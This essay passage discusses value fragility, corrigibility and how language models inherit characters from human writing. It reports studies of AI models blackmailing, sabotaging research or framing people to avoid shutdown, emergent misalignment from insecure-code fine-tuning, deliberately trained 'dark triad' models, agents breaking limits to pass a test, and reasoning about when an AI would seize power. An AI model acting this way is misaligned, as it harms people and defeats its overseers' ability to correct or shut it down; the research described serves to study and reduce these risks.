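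The general argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A weak optimiser chooses from a few familiar options, which a slightly wrong goal ranks much as the right one would. A strong optimiser searches a far larger set and picks whatever scores highest on the wrong goal. If the two goals are unrelated among such extreme options, its choice will be no better by the right goal than a random arrangement of matter.

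Yudkowsky made the original claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he wrote that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". He expected such a future to be dull, though he would welcome a strange one, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. An AI that wanted the feelings of love and discovery, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might spend eternity in a daydream. An AI that placed no value on consciousness might make great discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

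The boredom example shows how the damage grows with the AI's power. Suppose the first hour of the best experience is worth 1 to us, and the first hour of each of a million others is worth 0.9. Each further hour of the same experience is worth half as much as the one before. The AI doesn't discount repetition, so it always chooses the best experience. If it controls one hour of our lives, we lose nothing. If it controls two, we get 1.5 instead of 1.9. If it controls a million, we get about 2 instead of about 900,000.

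Weighting a value slightly wrong can do far less harm than leaving it out. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between friendship (x) and discovery (y), and a good future needs both, so its worth is x × y. An even split gives 2,500. An AI that cared slightly too much about friendship and split its effort 55 to 45 would give 2,475, a loss of 1%. One that ignored discovery would give 100 × 0 = 0. But if the worth were x + y, every split would give 100, so ignoring discovery would do no harm.

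Yudkowsky's three examples are all omissions, and he said that only some omissions would ruin the future. At other times he has suggested that the future's worth drops quickly with almost any small change in the values guiding it. Carlsmith complains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that nobody seems to have worked out rigorously when that would happen. Yudkowsky now relies less on cases where an AI's values are almost right. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says today's methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music, and he expects the resulting values to be much further from human ones.

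### Kindness as an accident

One reason to expect a wide miss is how people came to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, which is hard because brains are complicated. But their brains were much alike, so they evolved a shortcut, which was to imagine being the other person. What we imagine affects our own feelings, so we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe.

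An AI that learns to predict people can't take this shortcut, because it doesn't start with a body or brain like ours. Even evolved aliens might not have taken it. If they were good at arithmetic before they began living in large groups, they might have calculated exactly how closely they were related to each neighbour and helped accordingly, without developing general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders.

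They think accidents of culture also mattered. They attribute the end of most slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, and they aren't sure people would have reached the same view without such a religion. Many slaveholders were also Christians and defended slavery from the Bible, so the belief wasn't enough by itself. But that supports their broader point that moral progress depended on a good deal of luck.

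This is a good argument against expecting kindness to appear by itself in any sufficiently clever machine, but a weaker one against building it in on purpose, as Byrnes hopes to do.

If our values depend on details of brains and history, people with different brains and histories will have different values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. Knowledge can settle some disputes, as when legislators of all kinds agreed to restrict leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains, but they doubt that even perfect knowledge would settle them all. They argue that a large majority of people would press a button to stop all life on Earth from dying, so we can agree to prevent that without first solving moral philosophy. They are right about extinction, but agreeing to prevent it doesn't settle whose values a sovereign AI should have.

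### Whether people are safe from one another

In "An Even Deeper Atheism", Carlsmith uses "atheism" to mean refusing to trust that anything outside us will turn out to be good. Yudkowsky takes this attitude to nature and machines but still has some trust in human hearts. Carlsmith's deeper atheist doesn't trust those either. His challenge is that if small differences in values are fatal, most humans are as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI would be.

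The reasons for distrusting an AI seem to apply to people too. Soares expects the first AIs to have a tangle of motives, and their eventual goals to depend on how they happen to sort it out. Yudkowsky adds that evidence can expose a false belief, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing similar happens when a consistent agent wants the wrong thing. People also have tangled motives, and no such evidence corrects their goals either.

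People also don't all share the values that Yudkowsky treats as essential. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of worth. Selfishness makes people's values diverge further, because each selfish person wants the galaxy for themselves.

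Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that the only safe ruler would be you at this exact moment, since even your own values might shift slightly after you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. But someone who accepts value fragility needs a reason to reject the absurd conclusion, and any such reason might also apply to AI.

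One possible reason is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Philosophers who have spent their lives on ethics still disagree about whether preventing suffering is all that matters. This counts against quick agreement, though agreement may take longer than a lifetime.

A second argument is that limited resources can fully satisfy selfish desires. If a tiny fraction of one solar system could give a man and his family everything they wanted, he would have no selfish use for the rest of the galaxy. But some desires have no such limit, such as the wish to have more than everybody else. And the man would presumably spend what was left on his ideals, which is where the two utilitarians differ. Carlsmith also asks why, if this limit makes people safe, developers couldn't build it into an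 AI's desires too.

People may also be safe for one another because they care a little about what others want. Even a little care could do others a lot of good when there is plenty to share. A ruler who gave 1% of the galaxy to people with other values would be giving them over a billion stars. Carlsmith grants that values of this kind needn't be fragile, but he takes seriously the worry that niceness can easily be of the wrong sort. In Byrnes's example, a superintelligence with the wrong sort puts everyone on a heroin drip out of sympathy.

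The last possibility is that people are safe for one another because none of them can take over. As Carlsmith points out, human societies have never depended on everyone wanting the same things. We rely on checks and balances so that our safety doesn't depend on what our neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. On this view, the danger comes mainly from giving anyone that much power.

This explanation has the most evidence, given how differently Leopold II behaved in Belgium and the Congo. It is also the one that advanced AI is most likely to undermine. Carlsmith warns against assuming that several AIs would be safe because none of them ruled alone. One might want to make staples and another thumbtacks, and they could live in peace with each other while all humans died because they had nothing to trade. He concludes that agents with good values need some power, but not all of it.

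A reader of his essay objected to the idea that every newcomer with different values makes us worse off. If that were so, the reader argued, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, yet few people would rather live in a world of 800 million than one of 8 billion. The objection is fair if the newcomers are about as powerful as we are and join our society. The reader accepted that the result could be very different if the AIs were warlike or banded together against humans.

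### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's own remedy is to give a superintelligence the values people would have after reflection, the idea Dearnaley found too vague. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) breaks this idea into several parts.

The first is to imagine that we knew more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. The second is to imagine that we could think faster and so notice better ways to get what we want.

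The third is to imagine that we were more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. The AI concludes that, on reflection, Fred would not want to kill Steve. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were, and he wants an AI to serve what is humane.

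The AI would also have to imagine people growing wiser together, since someone who reflected alone would miss what others might teach them. It would then act only where everyone's extrapolated wishes fit together. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky wouldn't want the AI to fill our lives with cheesecake, but he might want it to stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have.

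If our wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, allows for more partial disagreement. If people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. If a procedure can't find that people want to stay alive, the procedure is probably at fault and somebody should design another.

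That is sensible for obvious failures. But we would then be judging the procedure by whether it gave answers we already accept, and a procedure that passed might repeat our mistakes. Arbital also warns that if an acceptable answer took a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see. It treats the idea as too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI.

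In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about a danger that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. In this method people bargain, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people are trolls who truly want everyone else to live in Hell. Count an empty universe as 0, Heaven as 1 and Hell as −100. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect

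0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Because this is slightly worse than nothing, the other 99% would accept almost any deal that avoided Hell, and the trolls could demand the whole future in return. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out his proposal.

### Values that reflection might not mend

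David Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people's bad values might survive any amount of thought. He worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism, and about ideological fanaticism, by which he means belief systems like Nazism or Stalinism that forbid doubt and treat critics as evil.

Ordinary selfishness worries him less, because most people care at least a little about, for instance, the welfare of animals, and technology may make it cheaper to act on that concern. Malevolence and fanaticism worry him more because both can make people value harm for its own sake. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. In a pilot survey, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. A pilot is weak evidence about religious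 people in general, and people can agree with a survey statement without being willing to act on it. But with advanced technology, even a much smaller group could create such a hell.

Yudkowsky's method works on Fred because Fred wishes he were free of hatred. Althaus notes that some people with malevolent traits would also get rid of those traits if they could, but others are proud of them and see empathy as weakness. If people in the second group became more like the person they wish they were, they could become crueller.

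The cruelty of fanatics often rests on false beliefs, which learning more ought to correct. But Yudkowsky's definition lets people decide which of their desires the extrapolation should count, and a fanatic would want it to keep his faith and leave out his doubts. He might think giving up his beliefs was the greatest possible evil, and use a powerful AI to make the world fit them instead. The requirement for broad agreement offers some protection, since nearly everyone else would object strongly to his plans, but only if the programmers weigh those objections properly. The case of the trolls shows that this is easy to get wrong.

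Even decent people's values might fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compared people to machine-learning systems, which often make bizarre mistakes on inputs unlike those they learned from. He saw no reason to think that human values are immune. A helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer applied. It could offer them pleasures they couldn't resist, as some people can't resist video games now. It could also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive while honestly trying to help them think, and somebody else's AI might do this deliberately.

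This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on reflection, because reflecting with a superintelligence's help is also an unfamiliar situation. Someone who came out of it with new values would feel wiser whether the AI had enlightened or misled them. Dai's comparison is only an analogy, and people do sometimes cope well with new conditions. But they have usually had generations to adjust, and with AI they might have only a few years.

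In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad raise a more basic doubt about starting from human values. They ask you to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovering that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we likewise have no good reason to trust our values, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right.

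Some of these arguments are aimed at particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species, and others at all of morality. Philosophers dispute both kinds. A common objection is that the same reasoning would discredit many beliefs besides moral ones. Another is that if right and wrong depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, there is no separate truth for evolution to have missed. Dale and Saad think this second objection helps less than it seems to, partly because it is a philosophical view that evolution might also have shaped.

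They point out that the arguments matter to AI even if they are unsound. People who knew more would know where their values came from and might abandon some of them, so a target based on what people would value after reflection could be far from anything we now recognise. An AI might also change its own values in response to such an argument. If it learned to reject tribal favouritism because of its evolutionary origins, it might also reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. In Choi and Bowles's model, self-sacrifice and hostility to outsiders evolved through the same wars, so an argument that discredited the hostility would discredit the self-sacrifice too.

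Developers have no easy way to prevent this. If they exclude debunking arguments from training, the AI will probably find them on the internet later. If they teach it to accept all such arguments, it will soon drop the values they gave it. If they teach it to accept only some, it may hide a change of mind until after its release, as a child in a strict religious household might hide her doubts until she leaves home.

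Dale and Saad also think humanity's moral record suggests that giving AI human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. The wars and massacres of the past century are enough to show that it could cause one. "As easily" is harder to support, because the record also includes the abolition of slavery and the eradication of smallpox, and nobody knows how to weigh these against the wars and massacres.

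### Doing without the right values

Carlsmith's response to these concerns is that we shouldn't try to build a sovereign AI. He thinks people don't need to like the world that a corrigible AI would most prefer, as long as the AI refuses opportunities to seize power.

To explain when an AI would refuse, Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live in hiding. Her choice depends on four quantities:

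- Satisfaction (S) is how much she values carrying on with her job.
- Ambition (A) is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would be on the run.
- Inhibition (I) is how much she minds the lying and stealing it would take.
- Failure aversion (F) is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, such as one that ends in prison.

In a simplified formula, which isn't Carlsmith's own, she steals if

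p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is her chance of success. Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 80 and S is 10. With p at 0.5 the left side is −5, so she keeps her job. With p at 0.99 it is 68.5 and she steals. If she minded lying and stealing much more, so that I was 95, it would be about 4 and she would stay honest even then.

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover assumes a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Its chance of success, p, is close to 1, and it can choose whichever method it minds least, which makes I small. Almost any ambition is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith points out that this applies even to an AI with perfect values, since it too would expect to do more good with more power. Better values would improve what it did after taking over, but wouldn't stop it from doing so.

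He therefore puts most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still partly contain. Societies control crime in a similar way, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Neither method has to be perfect if both work fairly well.

The teaching part depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. Power helps an AI that judges outcomes bring about the future it considers best, whereas an AI that judges actions only evaluates whether its next step is acceptable. For example, an AI that checks whether each action follows its instructions will let people switch it off today, even though it will then follow no instructions tomorrow. An AI that wanted to maximise the number of instructions it followed would have a reason to resist.

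Carlsmith suspects that judgments about actions can survive small errors better. Sorting new photographs into cats and other things requires only a roughly correct idea of a cat. Searching every possible image for the most catlike one requires a much more accurate idea, because the search will find any flaw in it. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI could still be safe if schmonesty matched honesty in the cases where lying would help it gain power. Similarly, we trust two honest people even though they may disagree about unusual cases.

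He says he has seen arguments that values are fragile, but no similar arguments that corrigibility is. This is a fair criticism of people who think any flaw in an AI's motives is fatal. But nobody has shown that corrigibility is robust either, and there is a well-known reason to doubt that it is.

People want AIs to pursue some long-term outcomes, such as growing a company over ten years. An AI with a strong goal and a rule against lying will look for ways to reach the goal without breaking the rule. It might mislead customers with carefully chosen true statements, or build a second AI that has no rule against lying. If its developers forbid these too, it will look for another loophole. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility.

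The other difficulty is deciding how much weight an AI should give a rule. If the weight is too small, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If the weight is infinite, the AI may put avoiding the smallest chance of breaking the rule above everything else, and refuse to answer a question in case the answer counts as a lie. Carlsmith thinks the weight has to be finite, so developers have to find a level that works in situations they haven't seen.

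One reader argued that Carlsmith had given up what made corrigibility attractive. The word originally described an AI with no wish to get around its limits, whereas in Carlsmith's version the AI's planning works against its rules. The reader also thought that people keep to such rules largely because they like to think of themselves as good, much as Byrnes describes, and that an AI without this pride would learn honesty only superficially. If so, human-like motives might help support corrigibility after all.

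Carlsmith observed in November 2025 that AIs that misbehaved had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, and that he had not yet seen one go rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following year fit this pattern, since they were trying to get through a test. They broke a limit they understood in order to reach an ordinary goal, which is no evidence of alien values. Carlsmith finds it extremely frightening to rely on AIs with strange motives to turn down power. He would use the first ones that seemed safe enough largely to find a way to avoid depending on their successors.

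## What language models take from human writing

Most current AI agents run on language models, which learn from human writing, so they may misbehave for recognisably human reasons. That writing includes love letters, ransom notes, war memoirs and novels about murderers. If models picked up motives in the same proportions as people have them, the rate of psychopathy among people would also predict its rate among AI systems.

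### From predicting text to playing a character

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

Predicting what someone will write is easier if you can tell what kind of person they are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A pretrained model ended the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to keep track of what each of them wanted and what Linda didn't know.

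A simplified formula for what the model learns is

P(next words) = Σ P(character) × P(next words given that character)

where the sum covers every kind of person who might be writing. Suppose that 90% of people on a forum are polite and insult somebody in 1% of their sentences, while the other 10% are rude and do so in 40%. The chance that an unknown writer's next sentence is an insult is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9%. If it is an insult, the chance that the writer is one of the rude ones rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that the following sentence is another insult is 33%. A single sentence therefore matters more than the share of rude people on the forum.

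A pretrained model will continue a sermon as a preacher would and a threat as a blackmailer would. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations between a user and an AI, rewarding helpful and honest replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly refines the assistant, one of many characters the model can already play.

Some odd behaviour fits this account. When somebody asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to train a model to write these things, but a human character might well write them.

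Language models also learn characters from stories about machines. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal and let it finish the sentence. The model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeovers. Its later training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips.

Anthropic is confident that this account captures an important part of how its assistants behave, but less sure that it captures everything. Later training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character. As developers make that training longer and more intensive, their models may resemble human characters less.

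### Whether human rates carry over

Dearnaley estimates that 2% to 4% of people have psychopathy, narcissism or antisocial personality disorder, and that most of them are not in prison. He infers that such people probably wrote a few per cent of the internet, generally while trying to hide these traits. He worries that a sufficiently capable model will detect the hidden traits better than most readers do.

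His population figure is reasonable, given how widely estimates for these conditions vary. His inference from the number of people to the content of the text is weaker. People with antisocial traits also write about everyday things like recipes and train delays, so only some of their writing would teach a model anything about callousness. Most callous characters in print were created by writers who are not callous themselves. A model could learn to write as a murderer from crime novels and court reports even if nobody with psychopathy had ever posted anything.

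His point about concealment is harder to dismiss. A model that predicts a swindler's emails well has to represent both what the swindler writes and what he wants. That makes the model useful for catching swindlers, but it also helps the model imitate them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an AI that only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could become more capable than any person, because it could run many copies of itself in parallel and share information among them very quickly. Such an AI could be a serious danger if it had also picked up an ordinary human wish to survive, or ordinary human moral flaws. For example, it could learn deception from the way people deceive one another to get what they want.

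A million copies of a competent, slightly dishonest accountant could do things that no accountant has ever done, even if none were cleverer than the original. This challenges Byrnes's view that imitation is fairly safe because it can't take an AI far beyond what people have done. Bengio and colleagues would rather build a "Scientist AI", which would learn to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. Given a swindler's email, it would estimate the probability that he was lying. It would have no goals of its own, and people could use it to check the actions that other AIs proposed.

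Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also trace the danger to normal human behavior. They think language models learn how people deal with one another, including sharing, obeying authority, taking turns and bargaining over prices. Most writing is about cooperation, so models are usually cooperative. But blackmail, on their account, is an extreme form of bargaining in which one side has nearly all the power, on the same scale as a take-it-or-leave-it contract from a monopoly. They expect a model to use such methods in situations where people often have, such as when it holds damaging information and faces being shut down. They think training makes these patterns less prominent but doesn't remove them.

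If Sornette and colleagues are right, counting people with psychopathy misses most of the problem, as it does for war. But a pattern's prominence matters a great deal. Nearly everyone who has read a thriller knows how blackmail works, and very few ever try it.

### Training models to have dark traits

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, March 2026) combines a human study with an experiment on AI to test how easily developers could bring out an antisocial character. The researchers first gave 318 adults a questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The participants also answered questions about empathy, played games involving risk and deception, and judged 20 moral dilemmas. Because of technical problems, only 277 participants had complete results.

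In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act served a greater good, such as hurting one person to save several. In the other half, the benefit was too small to justify the harm. In the deception task, participants could earn more by sending another player a false message that cost that player money.

Psychopathy was the easiest trait to predict. Low sympathy and a tendency to enjoy other people's pain, together with age and sex, accounted for about 54% of the variation in psychopathy, and none of the games or dilemmas improved the prediction. Machiavellian people were more willing to do harm for a greater good. Narcissistic people lied more for money and rated themselves as better at reading others' feelings, but the statistical model for narcissism did slightly worse on new data than guessing the average for everyone. Lulla and colleagues describe enjoyment of others' pain as the main link between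 the three traits, although lack of sympathy was more central in their network analysis.

They then fine-tuned seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which means they trained the finished models a little further. The training material was just standard personality questionnaires with the answers filled in. To create a Machiavellian model, for example, they used 36 statements and answered each with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the higher Machiavellianism score. There were 40 statements for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the 64 from use with its models. They also trained a version on all three sets and four "light" versions on the opposite answers.

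The results below are averages across the seven models. Trait scores run from 1 to 5 and come from a questionnaire that shares no items with the training material.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Accepts harm for a greater good | Accepts unjustified harm | Lies told, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 50% | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 71% | 54% | 1.43 |
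| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 68% | 40% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 71% | 50% | 1.53 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 72% | 44% | 1.44 |

The training statements included no instruction to lie or to approve of harm in a dilemma, yet the models did more of both. The light versions moved the other way, to an average trait score of 1.89. As measured by these tests, a few dozen questionnaire answers were enough to shift a model's character in either direction.

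Lulla and colleagues think the models closely mirrored the human profiles, and some details support this. The narcissistic models told the most lies and, like narcissistic people, rated themselves higher at understanding others' feelings. The Machiavellian models were the most willing to accept unjustified harm.

The overall match is looser, however. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever its training, and the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic ones did. In people, Machiavellianism was linked to accepting harm for a greater good but hardly at all to accepting unjustified harm. In the Machiavellian models, acceptance of unjustified harm rose by 32 percentage points, more than the 22-point rise in acceptance of harm for a greater good. Psychopathy in people had no clear link with lying in the experiment, but the psychopathic models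 lied about 50% more often than the originals. The training seems to have produced something closer to one generally malevolent character than to three distinct kinds of person.

The psychopathy scores rose the most. Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training had suppressed this trait without removing its underlying cause. But these scores also started lowest, so they had the most room to rise.

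These tests also recorded a model's answers, mostly as a number or a yes or no. No model had to carry out a long task in which callousness would have had consequences. The training left the models prone to very short replies, which damaged their general ability to follow instructions. The test questionnaire is well known, so the models had probably encountered descriptions of it in pretraining and could have learned which answers a dark character gives.

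### Narrow faults and broad misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues had already found that training a model on one narrow fault could change its whole character, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published an expanded account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole it doesn't mention.

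The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. In some other models the rate reached about 50%. The model still refused many harmful requests, so the training hadn't just removed its safeguards.

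Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. A competent, honest assistant would not hide a security hole, but a malicious one might, so each example counts as evidence that the assistant is malicious. As a rough model,

odds after training = odds before training × rⁿ

where n is the number of examples and r is how many times likelier a malicious character is to produce one than a decent character. Suppose that the odds start at the human rate for psychopathy, 1.2%, and that r is 10. After three examples the probability of a malicious character is 92%. If the starting rate were ten times lower, four examples would have the same effect. Real training is much less tidy and used thousands of examples, but the calculation suggests why the starting rate might matter so little.

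It also fits the results when the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on computer security. An honest assistant would supply it too, so r is about 1 and the odds barely change. In these experiments, the model learned to write the same insecure code without becoming broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child playing a bully on stage at school. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

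Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found signs of such a character inside GPT-4o. They broke down the model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns, called features, and compared them before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. So the fine-tuning apparently brought out a villainous character that the model could already write.

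The model's misaligned behaviour seems to come from villains in its training text, which is further reason to doubt that the number of real people with antisocial traits matters much. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its earlier behaviour.

### Moving character the other way

Anthropic has tried to improve a model's character by similar means. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models in fictional situations that gave them a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, often to avoid being shut down. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity to misbehave in 22% of cases on average.

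Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 situations similar to those it was tested on, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient method used conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice, for example about whether to get around a rule to achieve something worthwhile. The assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This brought the rate down to around 1% with about a tenth as much text as the first attempt. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better.

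The persona account offers a plausible explanation. An AI that refuses to blackmail someone might be honest or might only be afraid of getting caught, so the refusal alone is weak evidence about which character is speaking. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits an honest character better, though a skilled enough liar could also write one.

Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice did better on a broader audit of misconduct than the models trained on the dilemmas. Training directly on the dilemmas lowered the score on the dilemma test without making the model much safer elsewhere, so the test would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it.

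Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model, before it became an assistant, on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Some stories showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with criticism, because the researchers thought a character with good mental health would behave better in general. They aren't sure whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

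Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. In another experiment, cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues added descriptions of either good or bad AI behaviour to the pretraining text, and the finished assistants shifted towards the behaviour described.

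These results are reassuring only if they hold well beyond the tests. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, which show that some methods generalise far better than others. But Lindsey was writing at the same company seven months later, so his assessment is evidence that the better methods had not solved the problem.

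Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, so part of its good conduct was apparently tied to the character Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave somewhat different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe.

Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to which character is at work. His team increasingly looks at the models' internal activity instead.

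### How much the human rate matters

Antisocial characters fairly clearly remain available in trained models. Lulla and colleagues brought one out with 36 questionnaire answers, and Betley and colleagues did so without any text about cruelty. Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail happened because safety training had covered conversations but not situations in which the AI acts on its own, so the model reverted to how AIs behave in the text it had learned from. An antisocial character can therefore reappear by accident wherever training has left a gap, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can bring one out on purpose.

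How often people are callous doesn't predict how often an AI assistant will be. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in the dilemma experiments were all first trained on the same human writing, yet their rates of misbehaviour ranged from about 1% to 22%. A difference that large must come from the later training. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an assistant must be callous at least as often as people are. But showing that it is callous less often would require tests that cover the situations that matter, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

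If later training mostly rewards results, it might also make an AI more ruthless than nearly all the people whose writing it learned from, as Byrnes expects.

A language model can play many characters, and its character can shift during a conversation. This complicates the earlier calculation, in which either all million copies of an AI had a psychopathic character or none did. Christina Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found that emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual assistant character. If one conversation in 10,000 brought out a callous character, and each of the million copies had one conversation, about 100 would become callous, and the rest might help to catch them. But if the trigger were something all the copies encountered at once, such as the news that their developer was about to replace them, they could all change on the same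 day.

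## Human conduct as the yardstick for machines

To show that an AI is callous less often than people are, researchers have to test both, but few do. The choice of people also matters, because a careful driver, a tired one and a drunk one would set very different standards for a self-driving car.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine could count as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it couldn't tell it from a person. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version, with conversation limited to right and wrong. A machine that behaved badly could still pass this test by talking well, so they also considered giving the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had each done, with identifying details removed. But the judge might then recognize the machine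 because it behaved too well. In their third version, the judge says which of the two behaved worse, and the machine passes if it is picked no more often than the person.

Allen and his colleagues worried that even this test sets too low a standard. People often behave badly, so a machine could behave badly and still pass. The test also adds up many separate judgments, so a robot nurse that was kinder than a human nurse to 99 patients and poisoned the hundredth would pass easily. They thought we might reasonably expect more of machines than of ourselves.

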